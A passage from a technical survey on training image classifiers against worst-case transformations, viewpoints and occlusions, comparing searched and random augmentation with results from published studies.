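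Suppose each line is 21 pixels long and one pixel wide. The centred vertical line scores 21 − 1 = 20, because it shares one pixel with the horizontal line. If it moves up by three pixels, it still scores 17. If it moves sideways by one pixel, it no longer overlaps its old position, so it scores −1 and gets the label "horizontal". Vertical lines shifted sideways are therefore useful training pictures, while those shifted up or down add almost nothing. For horizontal lines, the reverse is true. Random augmentation wastes training pictures on the harmless shifts, but a search for high loss finds the useful ones.

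For real pictures, the search adjusts the six numbers of an affine map:

1. Start with the untouched picture.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each of the six numbers, and treat the loss as a straight-line function of them.
3. Find the change that raises this approximate loss most, without moving any number by more than 0.05.
4. Apply the change and return to step 2, for five rounds in all, so that no number moves by more than 0.25.

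The small steps keep the straight-line approximation reasonably accurate. Fawzi and colleagues use a linear-programming solver for step 3, but the answer is simple enough to write down directly:

$$\Delta\theta_i = 0.05 \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right)$$

Every number moves by the full 0.05 in whichever direction raises the loss.

The program first trains a network in the usual way, then continues with a slightly modified step. At each step, it picks a training picture at random and, with probability 0.3, runs the search and updates the weights on the altered picture. Otherwise it updates them on the original picture. Because the search uses the current weights, the altered pictures change as the network improves.

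Fawzi and colleagues tested this on MNIST, using only 5,000 training digits to make the task harder, and on Small NORB, a dataset of toy photographs. The random method in the table differs only in drawing the six numbers at random within the same limits. The invariance score is Manitest, where higher is better.

| Training | MNIST error | Small NORB error | MNIST invariance | Small NORB invariance |
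|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 1.84% | 6.80% | 1.62 | 0.26 |
| Random | 1.58% | 6.49% | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| Worst-case | 1.03% | 4.02% | 1.98 | 0.36 |

On the 10,000 MNIST test digits, training with worst-case augmentation led to 103 errors, compared with 158 for random augmentation and 184 for none. The gap between worst-case and random augmentation is larger than chance in the choice of digits would explain, but the gap between random augmentation and none could be due to chance. The error with random augmentation soon settled at about 1.5%, while the error with worst-case augmentation kept falling.

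The choice of nuisance space also seems to matter. AlignMNIST, an earlier method, draws random warps from a much more flexible family and does not search for the hardest one. It did at least as well on the same task, with an error of 0.84%.

One weakness of the comparison is that the search tends to push the six numbers towards their limits, while random draws fall anywhere in between, so the worst-case pictures were probably more strongly transformed on average. This may account for some of the gain.

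### Training on the worst of ten

Engstrom and colleagues tested this explanation for rotations and shifts. They wanted to train on the worst setting for each picture, but trying their whole grid would have been far too slow, and gradient search gets stuck too easily. So they drew ten random settings for each training picture, ran the network on all ten and trained on the one with the highest loss.

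The table compares this with standard training and with random augmentation over the same range. The full grid again has 775 settings, and a picture counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly at every setting.

| Dataset and training | Untouched | One random setting | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, random | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
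| MNIST, worst of ten | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Random augmentation was nearly enough on MNIST, but on ImageNet it barely improved worst-case accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points. Training on the worst of ten settings raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without a similar drop in ordinary accuracy. It even beat random augmentation on random settings, the test random augmentation is designed for.

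Choosing hard settings within the original range helped much more than enlarging the range. When Engstrom and colleagues widened the range of random rotations from 30° to 40° and allowed larger shifts, accuracy on the full grid rose only to 61.7% on CIFAR-10 and 33.9% on ImageNet.

Once failures become rare, ten draws often miss them. If a picture fails at 20% of settings, ten draws find a failure 89% of the time, but if it fails at 1%, only 10% of the time. Rare failures therefore have little influence on training, which may be why the CIFAR-10 network still failed somewhere on the grid for 31% of pictures. Engstrom and colleagues expect a more reliable search to improve the results further.

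Voting at test time removes some of the remaining errors. The program makes several slightly rotated and shifted copies of the picture, classifies each one and returns the most common label. Combined with worst-of-ten training, voting raised accuracy on the full grid to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet, but it multiplies the computation needed for every prediction. Voting can also reduce accuracy, as it did for the standard MNIST network, whose accuracy on the grid fell from 26.0% to 18.8%.

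### Training on bad viewpoints

Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT) applies the loop to camera positions. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) replace ViewFool's single cluster of bad viewpoints with 15, so that one run can cover several failing regions, and train the classifier on viewpoints drawn from these clusters.

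Speed was the main obstacle. In the extended version of the paper, Ruan and colleagues report that ViewFool takes 8 hours per object on one graphics card and the new search takes 3 minutes, largely because it uses a faster kind of neural radiance field. At those rates, searching all 900 objects in their training set would take 300 days with ViewFool and less than two days with the new search.

Even the faster search is too slow to repeat for every object throughout training, so VIAT searches all the objects once at the start. Then, in each of the 60 passes through the training data, it updates the bad regions of only one object per class. Each class has nine training objects, so it updates each object's regions about six or seven times. Between updates, VIAT draws new viewpoints from the old regions, which are wide enough to stay useful for a while. This is a compromise between using a fixed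 set of failures and running a new search at every step.

Late in training, the regions tended to shrink and the viewpoints became less varied. Ruan and colleagues noticed that objects of the same class, such as different sofas, have similar bad regions. So half the time, the program draws an object's viewpoint from the regions of another object in its class.

The trained networks were tested on 100 new objects, one from each class. Each cell gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 first and of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, second.

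| Training | ImageNet pictures | Bad views found by ViewFool | Bad views found by the new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% / 92.9% | 8.3% / 25.7% | 9.0% / 29.1% |
| Random views | 85.8% / 92.8% | 34.8% / 62.0% | 33.5% / 67.3% |
| VIAT with ViewFool | 85.7% / 92.7% | 55.1% / 79.5% | 58.8% / 82.0% |
| VIAT with the new search | 85.7% / 92.6% | 59.8% / 82.8% | 59.6% / 83.1% |

VIAT clearly did better than training on random views, and the improvement carried over to objects the networks had never seen. In Alcorn's study, retraining on bad poses had helped little with new objects, though that study used only one object per class, while VIAT used nine per class.

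The advantage of 15 bumps over one is less certain, because a difference of one to five points could be chance with only 100 test objects.

### Successors for larger models

VIAT takes a lot of computation for big models. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a ResNet-50 with VIAT on 1,000 objects takes about 400 hours on a graphics card. For CLIP and similar models, the paper replaces the search with a fixed collection of 4.6 million captioned views of about 95,000 objects. During training, the program picks out the views that the model represents most differently from other views of the same object, and trains the model to represent them more alike. The method still looks for the worst cases, but it chooses them from stored images, so it never has to render new ones.

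This raised the accuracy of three sizes of CLIP on viewpoint tests by 9 to 10 points on average. On tests with other changes, such as sketches instead of photographs, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.6 points, and it fell least for the largest model.

*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also applied the loop to robots. It tested models that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In a simulator, it used CMA-ES to search over the rotation of an object, the position and strength of a light, or the position of an ordinary image, such as a barcode, on the tabletop. It then trained one of the models, π0.5, on the failures. The table gives π0.5's failure rates.

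| Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Worst rotation found | 85.8% | 56.8% |
| Worst light found | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| Worst image position found | 45.5% | 24.3% |

Retraining roughly halved the failures from light and image position, but the robot still failed at more than half of the tasks with badly rotated objects. Some of those failures may not come from the network's perception, because the search allowed any rotation, and a cup lying on its side may be harder to grasp even for a robot that sees it perfectly. Rotation also changes which movement is correct, so it is not purely a nuisance here. The comparison is with the original model rather than one retrained on random rotations, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the search.

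### Cost per step

A neural network learns by running forward on a picture to get an answer, then backward to compute how to adjust its weights. If both runs take equally long, an ordinary training step takes the time of two runs. Training on the worst of ten variants of a picture requires ten forward runs and one backward run, which takes 5.5 times as long as an ordinary step. Engstrom and colleagues report roughly six times in practice. The table applies the same reasoning to other searches.

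| Search for each training picture | Approximate training time compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Five gradient steps on 30% of pictures | 2.5 times |
| Worst of ten random settings | 6 times |
| Full grid of 775 settings | 390 times |
| Random walk of 1,000 steps | 500 times |

Running a full random walk for every training picture at every training step is therefore impractical for a large dataset. A developer could borrow VIAT's solution and store the last configuration for each picture, then continue the walk from there for a few steps when that picture comes up again. The starting point would be slightly out of date, but the walk would not have to find the failing region from scratch.

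Another way to save time is to get more out of each altered picture. In 2019, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty to the loss:

$$L(w,x,y) + \lambda\, D\big(f_w(x),\, f_w(T_\theta x)\big)$$

$D$ measures how much the network's outputs for the original and the altered picture differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. (The Yang cited here is Fanny Yang, not Chenglin Yang.) With rotations and shifts in the same range as Engstrom's, the penalty removed about 20% of the remaining worst-case errors on CIFAR-10. Training on randomly altered pictures with the penalty worked about as well as ordinary worst-case training and took a fraction of the computation.

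### Does robustness cost ordinary accuracy?

Adversarial training on pixel noise usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Yang and colleagues prove that training for robustness to rotations and shifts need not do so. In their theorem, each picture forms a group with its allowed transformed versions. If the groups don't overlap and all pictures in a group have the same correct label, a sufficiently flexible network that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss. Pixel noise breaks the first condition because a picture halfway between a cat and a dog can be a noisy version of either.

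The theorem assumes unlimited data, so real networks can still lose a little ordinary accuracy. Engstrom's worst-of-ten network lost 1.3 points on CIFAR-10. But Yang and colleagues found that robust training improved ordinary accuracy on photographs of house numbers, where the digits are naturally tilted.

The theorem does not apply to occlusion boxes because a box can cover the only difference between two pictures and make them identical. The covered picture can then belong to two groups with different labels.

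VIAT lost at most 0.3 points of accuracy on ordinary pictures, although the Omniview-Tuning paper criticises this kind of training for trading accuracy for robustness. The loss may have been small partly because VIAT mixed 32 ordinary pictures with every bad view. But the test covered only 100 classes, and a general model such as CLIP has a wider range of abilities that this training could harm.

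Allowing too many configurations is a more serious danger. Taking the maximum then tends to select pictures in which nobody could recognise the subject, because those have the highest loss, and training on them teaches the network to guess. In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) use a very flexible nuisance. They pass each picture through a second network that normally reproduces or sharpens it, and search for small changes to that network's weights that make the output hard to classify. Without a limit, the search could produce a blank picture, so they allow each layer's weights to change by only about 1.5% and weaken any change that makes the output too unlike the original.

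### Learning the nuisance or the search's habits

A retrained network may do well against a search only because it has learned the configurations that search tends to find. Repeating the search cannot distinguish this from robustness to the nuisance, and a weak search can make any network look robust. The CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues trained with random augmentation kept 85.9% accuracy under gradient search and 79.9% under the worst of ten, but only 58.9% on the full grid.

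Testing on failures found by a different search is more informative. Dreossi and colleagues collected failures with several samplers, including cross-entropy sampling, which gradually shifts its draws towards settings likely to cause failures. On failures from this sampler, the original detector had 37.2% precision and 48.7% recall. Retraining on other failures from the same sampler raised these to 61.4% and 70.1%, and retraining on uniformly drawn failures raised them to 58.9% and 72.4%. The detector had therefore learned something that did not depend on the sampler. All the pictures came from one generator with 35 roads and 36 car models, so the result is weak evidence about real traffic.

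Ruan and colleagues made a similar comparison for VIAT and concluded that training with ViewFool's single-peaked distribution of viewpoints overfits to that search, but their table doesn't show this. A network that had overfitted to ViewFool should do better on ViewFool's views than on the other search's, but the ResNet-50 trained with ViewFool scored 55.1% on ViewFool's views and 58.8% on the other search's. The vision transformer shows the same pattern. ViewFool may have supplied slightly less useful training images.

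Networks can also learn incidental details of how a program alters pictures. Rotating a photograph leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues usually filled with black. Accuracy dropped significantly when they trained with black corners and tested with corners filled by mirroring the picture, or the reverse. Choosing between the two fillings at random during training mostly solved the problem. Developers should therefore vary such details in training and test on at least one version the network hasn't seen.

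Becoming robust to a nuisance that was absent from training is even harder, as Vasiljevic and colleagues found with blur. Calian and colleagues tested their method on 15 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 pictures, such as blur and fog, without training on those directly. Combined with two earlier methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, it had an average error of 7.8%, compared with 8.1% for DeepAugment and 10.9% for AugMix. The search thus added little to the gains from DeepAugment's random changes.

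Real pictures are the hardest test of a search that runs in a renderer. VIAT raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on difficult rendered views of new objects by about 50 points. On ordinary videos of five kinds of real object, the gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. Smaller gains are expected here because nobody chose these pictures to be the hardest for the network, but these gains are closer to what a user would notice.

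A vision transformer trained with VIAT scored 75.5% on ImageNet-V+, a set of 100,000 bad views published by Ruan and colleagues, compared with 11.8% after standard training. This result is not conclusive, because the views show the same 1,000 objects that supplied the training set. A stricter test would run a new search against the retrained network and then film real objects from the viewpoints that the search predicts to be bad, as Dong and colleagues did for an ordinary network.

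## Retraining on harmful occlusions

Engstrom and colleagues found that training on the worst of ten rotations clearly beat training on random ones. Searching is harder to justify for occlusion boxes, because random boxes already work well and take almost no computation to produce.

### Random boxes as the baseline

Two groups released methods in 2017 that cover randomly placed boxes in training pictures. DeVries and Taylor's Cutout places a plain square at a random position on each picture. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the other method, which covers about half of the pictures with one rectangle each. The program randomly picks the rectangle's area (between 2% and 40% of the picture), proportions and position, tries again if the rectangle doesn't fit, and fills it with random pixel values.

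This lowered a ResNet-18's error on uncovered CIFAR-10 test pictures from 5.17% to 4.31%, and a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet from 23.39% to 22.75%. Filling the box with an average colour worked about as well as random values (4.35% on CIFAR-10), while black (4.62%) and white (4.85%) helped less. Scattering noise over roughly as many separate pixels raised the error to 6.52%, so the changed pixels apparently need to form a block.

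Training with random boxes also reduces error on test pictures covered by random boxes. When a rectangle of random values hid half of each test picture, the retrained network's error was 56.4%, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary one. But the test rectangles had the same fill as the training rectangles, and nobody searched for the worst position, so this is weak evidence that the training protects against harmful boxes.

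### Why covering pictures often failed to help

Results on ImageNet were mixed, and another group reported that Cutout did not improve accuracy there. In *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, Fong and Vedaldi (2019) improved accuracy on the same test images just by changing how occluded images enter training. They therefore reject one possible explanation for the lack of improvement, that robustness to occlusion brings no benefit on ImageNet because its test images mostly show the whole object.

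In their method, every training step uses two copies of each picture, one whole and one partly covered. When they hid about half of the squares in a 4 by 4 grid, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 77.0%. Covering six randomly placed squares, each 84 pixels wide, gave 77.3%, although this was the best of 15 settings and they ran it only once. When they left the whole copy out of the step, the network usually did worse than with no covering. They don't know why the pairing matters, and it may not always be necessary, since Zhong and colleagues got a similar gain on ImageNet without it.

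Only the ResNet-50 gained noticeably. With the grid, AlexNet's best accuracy was 57.36%, compared with 57.34% without covers, and VGG-16 improved by 0.04 points. Eight large squares lowered AlexNet's accuracy to 55.0%. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that a network needs enough capacity to learn from heavily covered pictures.

Using two copies of each image doubles the computation in each training step, so they also gave the baseline two copies, both unoccluded. That alone raised AlexNet's accuracy from 56.4% to 57.3%. Without this control, the effect of the extra computation would have looked like a benefit of occlusion. Cropping and flipping the two copies differently made the baseline even stronger, bringing the ResNet-50 to 77.3% without occlusion. Adding six occluding squares raised this only to 77.5%.

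Fong and Vedaldi also tried covering the most salient region of each picture with a 56-pixel square. They found this region with a saliency map, which uses the network's activations and gradients to estimate which regions matter most for the correct label. With this method, the ResNet-50 reached between 76.2% and 76.6% accuracy, depending on the layer that supplied the map, compared with 76.7% for a random square of the same size. Choosing the location therefore showed no benefit, though one small square may be too little for a network that did best with six larger ones. Like the other results in their paper, these are accuracies on uncovered pictures, so they don't measure robustness to occlusion.

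### A second network that hides features

Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017), in *A-Fast-RCNN*, trained a second network to choose what to hide. They worked with Fast R-CNN, a detector that finds objects in a picture and labels them. It describes each candidate object by a small grid of features, 6 by 6 cells in the AlexNet version. The second network selects cells, and the program sets their features to zero, which is a rough equivalent of covering part of the object. Training has four stages:

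1. Train the detector alone for 10,000 steps.
2. Slide a window, one third as wide and as high as the grid, over each object's features. Blank the cells under it and note the position that gives the highest loss.
3. Train the second network for 10,000 steps to predict these positions.
4. Train both networks together. The program takes the half of the grid that the second network rates most harmful and blanks a random selection from it, amounting to a third of the whole grid. The detector trains on the result, and the second network trains on the masks that lowered the detector's scores most.

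The random selection in the last stage keeps the masks varied. One of the two images in each training step stays unaltered so that the detector does not overfit to damaged features.

The detector was tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs with 20 classes of object. Scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without false alarms. The AlexNet version scored 57.0 when trained with nothing hidden, 57.3 with random cells hidden, and 57.7 when the program searched every window position and used the worst. When a second network chose the masks, the score was 57.5 if that network was frozen after the third stage and 58.5 if it was trained jointly with the detector. The frozen network could not adapt as the detector improved, so its masks became outdated, as a fixed set of failures does.

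Joint training beat random hiding by 1.2 points with the same number of cells hidden. However, Zhong and colleagues later matched it with a better random method, which put rectangles on the pictures themselves and needed no second network. With a VGG-16 detector and the same training schedule, the baseline scored 69.1. The second network raised the score to 71.0, or 71.4 with another network that rotated features. Random rectangles over the picture and over each object raised it to 71.5.

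Hiding features also introduced new errors. The retrained detector labelled a wheelchair as a bicycle, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training on bicycles whose wheels were hidden.

### Covering what a trained network relies on

*Adversarially Occluded Samples for Person Re-identification* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2018) is the closest of these studies to the 2016 proposal. In person re-identification, a network receives a photograph of a pedestrian and must find the same person in pictures from other cameras. The people in the test set do not appear in the training set.

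Huang and colleagues first train a network in the usual way. They then slide a plain square, covering 10% of the picture, over every training picture in steps of 10 pixels, and record the network's confidence in the correct person at each position. If $p$ is the confidence without the square and $p_i$ is the confidence with the square at position $i$, they choose position $i$ with probability

$$q_i = \frac{\max(p-p_i,\,0)}{\sum_j \max(p-p_j,\,0)}$$

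After training, $p$ is close to 1, so $p-p_i$ nearly equals the miss probability, $1-p_i$. For one box of fixed size with a flat prior over positions, this gives nearly the distribution that Fawzi and Frossard sampled. The program doesn't need a random walk, because the square has only about 160 positions and it can try them all.

Finally, they train a new network from the original starting weights, replacing each picture with a covered copy half the time. The boxes were chosen to harm the old network, but Huang and colleagues found that separately trained networks are sensitive to almost the same regions.

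The table gives mean average precision on three datasets of street and campus photographs. Here it measures how high the correct person's pictures rank in the search results.

| Boxes used in training | Market-1501 | CUHK03 | DukeMTMC-reID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 37.0 | 57.3 |
| Least harmful position | 66.6 | 36.5 | 57.4 |
| Random position | 69.6 | 41.2 | 60.9 |
| Most harmful position | 70.4 | 41.7 | 59.5 |
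| Drawn in proportion to harm | 70.4 | 43.3 | 62.1 |

Randomly placed boxes gave between two thirds and three quarters of the gain from boxes whose positions were sampled in proportion to harm. Sampling by harm scored 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than random placement across the three datasets, but Huang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. Always using the most harmful position was worse than random placement on DukeMTMC-reID, probably because the boxes were too similar and the network rarely saw the most useful part of a person. Boxes in the least harmful position hardly changed the scores, so adding variety alone was not enough.

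This is fairly good evidence for the 2016 proposal, though random boxes already give most of the improvement. The samples should also stay varied, which they do when a program draws them from a distribution instead of taking the maximum.

### Searching for a rectangle, then optimising its pixels

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, wanted to protect classifiers from attackers who wear patterned eyeglass frames or put stickers on road signs. Training on pixel noise gives little protection against these attacks, so they trained on images partly covered by rectangles with optimised patterns. Optimising a pattern at every position would take too long, so they first chose the position using a plain grey rectangle.

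The exhaustive search tries the grey rectangle all over the image and keeps the position with the highest loss. The rectangle moves 5 pixels at a time on faces, which are 224 pixels wide, and 2 pixels at a time on road signs, which are 32 pixels wide. The network runs once per position, or about 2,000 times for a face and 256 times for a sign.

The faster search computes the gradient of the loss once, for the uncovered picture, and scores each possible rectangle $R$ by the squared gradients inside it:

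$$s(R)=\sum_{i\in R}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

A high score means that small changes to the pixels in that area would strongly affect the loss. The program tries the grey rectangle only at the positions with the highest scores, 30 for a face and 10 for a sign. This shortcut can miss the worst position because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and the rectangle makes a large one.

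With the position fixed, the program optimises the pattern $\delta$ inside the rectangle:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

Each step moves every colour value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clipping keeps the values within the permitted range. With 50 steps, $\alpha$ is 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The pattern may differ from mid-grey by up to half the scale, which allows any colour. The network then trains on the finished pictures for five passes through the training set.

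For faces, Wu and colleagues used ten people and rectangles covering about 10% of the picture. For signs, they used 16 types of US road sign and rectangles covering about 5%. They tested the networks with three digital attacks that differ from the training rectangles:

- Eyeglass frames with optimised colours. The retrained networks were far more accurate than those trained on pixel noise, and exhaustive search was slightly better than the gradient-guided one.
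- Stickers on stop signs, made of several small rectangles in fixed places, with patterns optimised for up to 1,000 steps.
- Adversarial patches, with one pattern designed to work on many pictures and placed at random.

The table gives accuracy for the last two attacks. Randomized smoothing is a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and uses the classifier's most common prediction. The results for retraining on faces use the 100 by 50 pixel rectangle.

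| Network | Ordinary signs | Stop signs with stickers | Faces, 10% patch | Faces, 20% patch | Faces, 25% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 25.0% | 41.2% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Trained on pixel noise | 97.0% | 42.5% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.2% | 62.5% | 36.3% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| Rectangles, exhaustive search | 92.5% | 90.5% | 97.8% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| Rectangles, gradient-guided search | 95.8% | 84.0% | 96.8% | 57.5% | 24.6% |

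Retraining on rectangles worked much better than the other defences, even though the attacks had different shapes. It also helped against triangles and a heart that covered 8% of the face. The retrained face network withstood patches somewhat larger than the training rectangles, but its accuracy fell sharply when the patch covered 25% of the picture. It was no better than the ordinary network against faint noise over the whole picture.

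The evidence favours exhaustive search less clearly than the table suggests. The sticker test had only 40 stop signs, so the gap between 90.5% and 84.0% amounts to fewer than three signs. Wu and colleagues tried both searches with eight combinations of rectangle shape and number of pixel steps, and exhaustive search did better in five. On faces with a 20% patch, the order reversed when the training rectangle was 70 by 70 pixels: exhaustive search gave 63.2% and gradient-guided search 92.2%.

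On signs, exhaustive search also lowered ordinary accuracy by 6 points. One likely reason is that a rectangle can hide the part of a sign that carries its meaning, so the network learns to guess. In one example, the rectangle changed the network's answer from a speed limit of 45 to 30.

Wu and colleagues did not train a network on rectangles in random places, or on plain grey rectangles, so their results can't show how much of the protection came from searching for where to put the rectangle and how much came from optimising its pixels.

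### Separating the place from the pixels

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, provide most of the missing comparisons. They used CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, with 8-by-8-pixel patches that covered 6.25% of each image. They kept the patches out of the central 10 by 10 pixels so that the object stayed recognisable.

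Their search changes the patch's position and pattern together. It starts the patch at a random position, then alternates between updating its pixels and possibly moving it. The full version tries shifting the patch 2 pixels up, down, left and right, and makes the move that raises the loss most, if any does. A version that needs less computation tries only one random direction each time.

The table shows how networks trained in different ways performed against the full search. The program attacked each picture from 33 starting points, with up to 1,000 steps. A picture counts as an error if the network mislabelled the original or if any attempt succeeded.

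| Patches used in training | Error, CIFAR-10 | Error, German signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Random place, random pixels | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| Fixed place, optimised pixels | 85.1% | 93.9% |
| Random place, optimised pixels | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| Searched place (one direction), optimised pixels | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| Searched place (four directions), optimised pixels | 45.1% | 10.6% |

When patches were placed at random, optimising their pixels lowered the error by 37 points on CIFAR-10 and 64 on the signs. Searching for the position as well lowered it by another 18 and 6 points, respectively. Varying the position is essential, because on the signs, optimised patches in one fixed corner protected less well than random pixels in random positions.

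Retraining on optimised pixels gave a large benefit partly because the test patches had optimised pixels too. The benefit does not carry over to plain boxes, which have no pattern to learn. The comparison by Huang and colleagues is more relevant to a developer worried about occlusion by phones and lamp posts.

Rao and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, error fell from 9.7% to 8.8% with the full search, and on the signs it stayed at 2.7%. They report that accuracy would have dropped significantly without the protected centre, which fits the losses Wu and colleagues saw with rectangles that could be placed anywhere.

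Training with patches in random places can also fail. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations*, trained networks to decide whether two photographs show the same person. When they trained on real photographs with optimised patches in random places, the network overfitted, and its loss on new people rose as training continued. They suspected that the pairs were too easy, because when two people face in different directions, a network can tell the photographs apart by pose and learn little about the faces.

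Arvinte and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make harder pairs. The generator redraws a photograph of one person with another person's identity, keeping the pose, hair and background. They tested the networks against an impostor who searches for the best place for a small square patch. They score a network by the probability that it rates a matching pair as more alike than a non-matching one, so guessing gives 0.5. Training on real pairs gave 0.70 with random places and 0.84 with searched places, while training on generated pairs with random places gave 0.85. The test had only 27 people, so the last two results are effectively equal. Harder training pairs can apparently replace the search for places during training.

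### Matching the network to the amount of cover

The amount of cover used in training also matters. Huang and colleagues found that larger boxes helped only up to a point, and Wu and colleagues' face network failed when the patch was much larger than the training rectangle. *OASIC* deals with this by training several networks on pictures of cars with random grey covers. The maximum share of the picture that can be covered differs for each network, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Each network did best when the actual cover was close to its own maximum, and no single network was best at all levels of cover.

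For a new picture, the program compares small regions with those in clean reference pictures of cars. Regions that match poorly are probably part of something in front of the car. The program paints them grey, which removes misleading texture, and uses the average mismatch to estimate how much of the picture is covered. It then chooses the network whose maximum coverage in training is closest to this estimate.

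The full method beat a network trained on cars behind vegetation by 18.5 points and one trained on uncovered cars by 23.7, measured by the area under a curve that summarises accuracy over all severities. The method needs no search for harmful places, but a developer has to train and store eleven networks. It also depends on locating the cover, which becomes difficult when most of the car is hidden. With rubble covering 80% of the picture, the locating step scored 58%, where guessing would score 50%. The covers were cut-outs of real foliage, smoke and rubble pasted onto photographs, so how well the method works on naturally hidden cars is still unknown.

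### Comparisons at equal training cost

Training on searched boxes usually takes more computation than training on random boxes, and the extra computation might help even if used in another way. Fong and Vedaldi control for this with their doubled baseline, but Huang and colleagues do not. Their search runs the network about 160 times on each picture, while 60 passes of ordinary training take about 120 runs per picture, counting forward and backward runs equally. Including training the first network, their method takes about 400 runs per picture, more than three times as many as training on random boxes.

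Rao and colleagues compared the methods directly by giving each one 50 forward passes per attacked picture. The errors are again for the full search.

| Training method | Forward runs | Backward runs | Error, CIFAR-10 | Error, German signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random place, 50 pixel steps | 50 | 50 | 35.7% | 20.0% |
| One direction, 25 pixel steps | 50 | 25 | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| Four directions, 10 pixel steps | 50 | 10 | 56.5% | 23.2% |

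On CIFAR-10, using passes to optimize the occlusion's pattern worked better than using them to search for its location. On the signs, searching in one direction worked best. The budgets are not quite equal, because each pixel step also needs a backward pass. Random placement used 100 passes in total, compared with 75 and 60 for the searches. This probably doesn't change the result on CIFAR-10, since even the four-direction search with 25 pixel steps, which takes about 150 passes, left an error of 45.1%, well above the 35.7% for random placement.

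Arvinte and colleagues report that training for face verification took 11 hours with randomly placed occlusions and generated pairs, and 25 hours with occlusions placed by search. The 11 hours exclude about 14 hours for training the generator, so the totals are about the same unless a developer already has a generator or can reuse the one they train.

### Searching again after retraining

A new search still finds many failures after retraining. On CIFAR-10, Rao and colleagues attacked the network trained with random places and 25 pixel steps, keeping the attacking patch in its initial position. With 3 starting points and 100 pixel steps, the error was 18.1%. It rose to 33.0% with 30 starting points, and to 57.2% with 3 starting points and 1,000 steps. A developer who ran only the short search would have underestimated the error by a factor of about three. The error of the network trained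 with the four-direction search rose less, from 24.4% under a short search to 45.1% under the long one.

The face-verification networks were especially weak when someone tried to avoid recognition rather than pass as another person. Arvinte and colleagues set the decision threshold so that 5% of ordinary decisions of one kind would be false alarms. At that threshold, the network trained with generated pairs caught 25.2% of attempts to avoid recognition, and the one trained with searched places caught 19.8%.

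There is less evidence for plain boxes. Huang and colleagues searched again after retraining and show pictures in which the sensitive regions have shrunk. In their examples, the retrained network still finds the right person when a box covers the most harmful part of the photograph. They don't count how many pictures still have a box that a new search could find and that causes an error. Comparing that count between networks trained on random boxes and networks trained on searched boxes, using equal computation, would be the most direct test of the 2016 proposal.

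## Checking that no harmful occlusion remains

If a developer retrains a network on harmful boxes, searches again and finds nothing, the search may still have missed some failures. Even the methods for estimating rare failure probabilities sometimes missed failures. To rule out failures, a program has to try every configuration or prove something about many of them at once.

### Trying every box

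How much the boxes may vary determines whether a program can try every possibility. A box of 32 by 32 pixels on a picture of 224 by 224 has 193 possible positions along each axis. A rectangle of any size has 224 × 225 / 2 = 25,200 possible pairs of left and right edges, and as many pairs of top and bottom edges. The table's count for three rectangles is divided by six because their order doesn't matter.

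| What may vary | Number of configurations | Time at 1,000 pictures per second |
|---|---|---|
| Position of one 32 by 32 box | 37,249 | 37 seconds |
| Position and size of one rectangle | 635 million | about a week |
| Position and size of three rectangles | about 4 × 10²⁵ | about 10¹⁵ years |

The check in the first row is easily feasible, and its result is a proof for that picture, network, box size and colour. Trying all 16.7 million colours as well would take about 20 years per picture.

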